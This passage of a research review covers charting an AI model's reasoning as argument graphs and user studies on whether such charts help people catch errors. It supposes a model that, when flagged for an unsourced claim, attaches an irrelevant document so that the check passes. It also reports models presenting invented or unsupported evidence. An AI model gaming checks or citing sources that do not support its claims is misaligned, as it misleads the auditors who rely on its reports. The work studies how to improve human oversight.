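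- *VeriGraph* (2026) links each number in a data analysis to the calculation behind it. In a payments report with about twenty such numbers, the graph revealed two slightly different statements of the same hourly peak in fraud.
- *ProCARE* (2026) removes any claim that lacks validated evidence, or rewrites it as a limitation.
- *AutoResearch* gives each claim a status by a fixed rule. A claim that never had accepted evidence is "unsupported", while one that has lost its evidence is "stale".

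The last distinction would help an auditor of the bridge report. C2 would be unsupported from the start. If it had instead begun with an accepted source that the auditor later rejected, it would be stale, and the auditor would know to look for decisions people made while the source was still accepted.

Other parts are still proposals. Moghaddam offers worked examples and guarantees that follow from the design, but no experiment. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) proposes a formal language in which agents would write scientific arguments, and proves that a checking program would always finish and would report everything an accepted claim depends on. The proof concerns the links between claims, so it doesn't show that the starting claims are true or that scientists could express their arguments in this language.

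The main guarantee in Moghaddam's design is also narrower than it sounds. The first test requires each claim to link to evidence, and the exact program can confirm that the link exists and leads to an approved source, but it can't tell whether the source supports the claim. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which calls for similar records in research on the inner workings of AI models, warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor.

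The repair step could make this worse. When the program rejects C2 for having no source, the model's easiest repair is to attach the closest document it has, such as a 1988 council minute about repainting the railings. The graph would then pass, and the auditor, who could see the gap below C2 on the original chart, would have to open the minute to find that it has nothing about the deck.

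## Studies of people who read charted reasoning

Even a correct chart helps an auditor only if they catch more errors, or catch them faster, than they would with plain text. Several recent experiments have tested this with short puzzles and school mathematics. Other researchers have tried charting tools on longer material, but without a comparison group.

### Maps drawn for the experiment

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Graphionale*. They first showed ten people rough maps of a model's explanations. The participants complained that boxes holding whole sentences were like "reading the text again", and that large maps were tiring to move around.

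The program they then built gives GPT-5.4 a question and an answer to defend. The model writes an argument map with one claim in each box and arrows that mark support or objection. A second step shortens each claim to a few words. Readers can hover over a box to see the full sentence and fold away branches they don't need. The model also turns the map into ordinary text with headings and bullet points, so both versions have the same content.

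This comparison is fair but narrow. The text readers also got claims that were already separated and ordered, so the experiment tests only whether drawing the claims as a map helps. The maps are also arguments written to fit a given answer, and don't show how a model reached it.

Two people checked 180 maps, 120 for right answers and 60 for wrong ones. Only five maps had structural faults, and in each case the fault was too many arrows. Among the maps for right answers, 13 percent contained redundant steps and 8 percent contained claims about an image that nobody could reliably verify. Among the maps for wrong answers, half contained a wrong conclusion drawn from valid evidence, 43 percent contained false or invented evidence, and 17 percent lacked something essential. These faults, which a careful reader could find, were almost absent from the maps for right answers.

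### Better on verbal problems, worse on visual ones

Wang and colleagues recruited 204 people online and assigned them at random to maps or text, and to verbal or visual problems. The four groups had 46 to 57 members each. The verbal problems were logic puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The visual problems showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing.

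Each person answered 15 questions, five easy and ten hard. For each question, they gave an answer, read the model's reasoning and could then change their answer. In five cases, the reasoning defended a wrong answer. The table shows the difference between maps and text in percentage points. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the researchers' statistical model, and the researchers did not report those differences as significant.

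| Measure | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust: followed the model when it was wrong | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Under-trust: rejected the model when it was right | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Error correction: rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Appropriate trust: followed right answers and rejected wrong ones | about +3 | −16.5 |

On hard verbal problems, maps reduced over-trust by 19.9 points and raised error correction by 18.2 points. They showed no benefit on easy verbal problems, but each person saw only one easy problem with wrong reasoning, so this is weak evidence that maps don't help there.

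The overall gain on verbal problems was small because the model was right two thirds of the time, and maps did not help people accept right answers. If the estimates in the table were exact, maps would cause more misjudgments than they prevented when fewer than about 15 percent of the answers were wrong. The estimate for under-trust is too uncertain for that threshold to be reliable. Still, a tool that makes readers more critical will be most useful where errors are common or serious.

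The researchers attribute the poor results on visual problems to a mismatch between the map and the task. To check a claim about a shape, readers had to look back at the picture and remember it while they followed the boxes. In a logic puzzle, they could check each step against the written clues. Research reports are mostly text, so the logic puzzle results are more relevant here, except where a report relies on photographs or charts. In the bridge report, for example, a map could show that C6 depends on the inspection but could not help anyone interpret the inspector's photographs.

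### Why preference is a poor guide

Readers' opinions of the maps were almost the opposite of their results. On verbal problems, where maps improved results, readers rated them lower than text on a seven-point scale, by 0.76 points for satisfaction and 0.72 for usability. On visual problems, where maps worsened results, readers rated them higher than text, by 0.74 points for satisfaction and 0.68 for helpfulness. They found maps more demanding than text on both kinds of problem, by 0.53 points on the verbal ones and 0.94 on the visual ones.

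One reason is that readers don't know which errors they have missed. On visual problems, map readers spent 28 seconds on each question and text readers spent 37, so the maps may have made readers feel they understood the reasoning without checking it. On verbal problems, a map could also seem worse because it exposed the model's mistakes. One participant complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic", and added that this had ended their trust in the model, which is a good outcome for an auditor.

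Each person who gave these ratings saw only one format, so the ratings are not quite preferences. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six ways of writing out a model's reasoning, none of them a graph. Each participant looked for errors in six versions of one problem, some with a planted mistake.

| Format | Liked best overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
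|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

The most popular format was one of the worst for locating errors. More people also chose the series of smaller questions than plain steps as the best for this task, although the series of questions produced the most false alarms.

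These percentages come from small counts. The false alarm rates for plain steps and smaller questions are consistent with 2 in 26 and 5 in 24, and the most popular format beat plain steps by only two votes. The formats also differed in wording and length, because GPT-5 wrote each one separately. The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on preference than for any particular format.

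### Locating the faulty step

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared a graph with three other ways of displaying solutions to school mathematics problems. They randomly assigned 125 university students to one of the four displays. One was plain text, and the other three let students move through the solution as text, lines of simple code, or a graph with arrows between quantities. Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps and named the faulty step in any that seemed wrong.

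| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Readers scored significantly higher on both accuracy measures with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text. The time they took did not differ significantly between any two displays. Readers using the graph were not significantly better at judging solutions than those using the other interactive displays. All three interactive displays summarized the problem, showed each quantity in the same color throughout and placed the question beside the solution. These shared features may account for much of the gain.

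Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90 percent, more than any group achieved. The figures for locating the faulty step are therefore more informative. With only one correct solution, the experiment shows little about false alarms. The paper also gives the same overall test statistic for judging solutions, locating errors and time, and at least some of those are probably copying mistakes.

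Lim and colleagues found that plain steps worked best, but their structured formats added plans and templates for people to read. Zhou and colleagues kept the steps and changed how they appeared on the screen. The two studies' results seem to conflict, perhaps because a chart helps when it replaces some of the reading but not when it adds to it.

Long reasoning is harder to draw. For *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried a diagram of boxes and arrows on four experts, then dropped it. One expert liked the arrows, but the others preferred a timeline or nested boxes because crossing lines made dense reasoning hard to follow. In the main study, 18 people used the timeline, the nested boxes and the raw text. They understood the model's strategy better with the two visual formats than with the raw text, and found the work less demanding. However, the study measured comprehension,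 and a reader can understand an argument without noticing that one of its facts is false.

### Following a wrong answer back

*ReasonDiag*, the tool in *When the Chain Breaks*, keeps the arrows but shows them selectively. It displays the steps of a model's reasoning as a row of dots, with suspected errors in red. A red outline marks a step that looks sound but depends on a suspected error. This roughly matches the distinction between original and inherited errors. Clicking a step highlights the steps it depends on and the steps that depend on it.

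One participant, an undergraduate in mathematics who knew little about AI, used an interactive chart of a model's reasoning on a calculation with 97 steps. She hid everything except the final answer, which had a red outline, then clicked it and followed the red path back to the step where the error began. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands but did not reduce the thousands digit. She also found places where this error had led to impossible digits, such as 10, and the model had gone back to adjust earlier ones.

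An auditor would want this procedure for getting from C10 to C2. A second case resembled the fault in C2 even more closely. The question was how many times a baseball player had batted in 1977, and the model first gave some statistics that it marked as uncertain. Later steps repeated them as facts without any new evidence. The participant, a doctoral student in machine learning, discovered this by tracing the answer back and reading the original wording. He also found that the model had brought up another player and then dropped him without making the comparison.

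Sixteen people aged 18 to 31 used the tool in sessions of about 50 minutes. They had to judge whether two pieces of reasoning were correct, locate the errors and explain them. On a seven-point scale, they gave the tool an average of 6.25 for locating errors and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. The paper says the tool helped "compared to reading plain texts alone", but no group read plain text alone, and ratings are a poor measure of how many errors people found.

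The red marks also need checking. In a test on 13 pieces of reasoning, the program flagged about 80 percent of the faulty sentences, but only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were faulty. The researchers chose this balance because a person can dismiss a false alarm more easily than find an unmarked error. The program also flags a factual claim when it finds no evidence either way, so it would probably flag C2, along with any true claim that appears only in the town's paper files. Participants also found dense links hard to read. One said that with many crossing lines, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

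### GroundWork

Analysts usually build an argument from many documents and may revise it for weeks. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets people and a model work on the same argument graph. The model extracts claims from a set of documents and labels each as a part of an argument in Toulmin's scheme. This extracted graph stays fixed, and the analyst builds a separate working graph from it. The model can propose additions to the working graph, but a person must approve each one before it is added.

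An analyst can also set a piece of evidence aside to see what support remains. In the bridge report, this would mean setting C2 aside and rechecking C10. When a change makes one of the model's earlier summaries out of date, the program marks that summary as stale. The new judgment then comes from the model rather than a fixed rule, so it may still be wrong about what depends on what.

In one of the researchers' three examples, a lawyer tests the claim that a failure to report a man's criminal record led to a mass shooting. She sets aside an inspector general's report, which removes half the supporting evidence. In another, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer treatment helps patients. Sixteen pieces of evidence support the claim and four oppose it, but 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice. The argument depends on a warrant that results in mice will carry over to people, which appears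 in none of the papers, so she limits the claim to mice. An auditor would need to examine the unstated rule behind C6 in the same way.

These examples show how someone could use the program, not how often real users would succeed. The rest of the evaluation was hour-long guided sessions with four experts: a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. It did not compare the program with other tools. The experts recognized the parts of an argument from their own work, but said they could not tell from a link marked "supports" how much a source should count. The lawyer, for example, would give a Supreme Court ruling more weight than several lower-court rulings. The data analyst worried about losing control, and valued sorting documents by hand as a way to understand them.

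### From puzzles to long reports

The controlled experiments used tasks much smaller than an audit. Solutions had at most seven steps in the mathematics study and about four in the comparison of six formats, while a research report can contain hundreds of claims. Few people could take in a map of that size at once. Even on a single puzzle, 17.5 percent of the people reading verbal maps complained about the branching.

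The puzzles also included clues that gave readers nearly everything they needed to check a step, but checking C2 requires looking outside the bridge report. A map may help the reader decide which record to open, but these experiments did not measure that. They also did not ask people to list everything that must be withdrawn after a claim fails, the task on which a dependency graph should most clearly outperform text.

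Participants knew they were supposed to judge the reasoning, and in *Graphionale* they could earn a bonus for accuracy. A council reading a report for advice may not be looking for errors. Even among the paid participants, over-trust on verbal problems fell mainly among people who said they enjoyed demanding thought. Those people also became more likely than others to reject right answers when they used maps.

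Practice in diagramming arguments may improve logical reasoning. Simon Cullen and colleagues reported in 2018 on a 12-week seminar at Princeton University in which students diagrammed arguments from philosophy papers. The students improved more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, by about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, and those in it also received weekly individual feedback, so the diagrams may not account for all of the difference. The students also spent a whole term learning to draw diagrams, so the result may not apply to someone who reads a finished one after a short tutorial.

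### Whether a neat chart lends credit to bad reasoning

Wang and colleagues conclude that maps led people to over-trust the model on visual problems. Their evidence is mixed. Over-trust seems to have risen, but the clearer change was that people rejected more right answers, which means they trusted the model too little. On verbal problems, maps made people less likely to accept bad reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a map makes an argument more convincing in general.

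However, anyone who compared those maps with the question could see their faults. The greater danger in a report is a fault that the chart doesn't show, such as a citation that does not support its claim. Shortening claims to fit in boxes can also remove qualifiers, so that "about 30 years" in C3 becomes "30 years". In *ReasonDiag*, a step with no red mark may reassure a reader, though the program missed about a fifth of the errors in its test.

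Numbers can add to the false impression of rigor. *IntelliProof* (Eskandari Miandoab, Kowalyshyn and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that charts essays and scores each claim's credibility using a model's assessments of the evidence and links. The paper reports no study of how readers respond to the scores. Vink and colleagues advise examining a coherent structure rather than taking it as evidence that the reasoning is sound.
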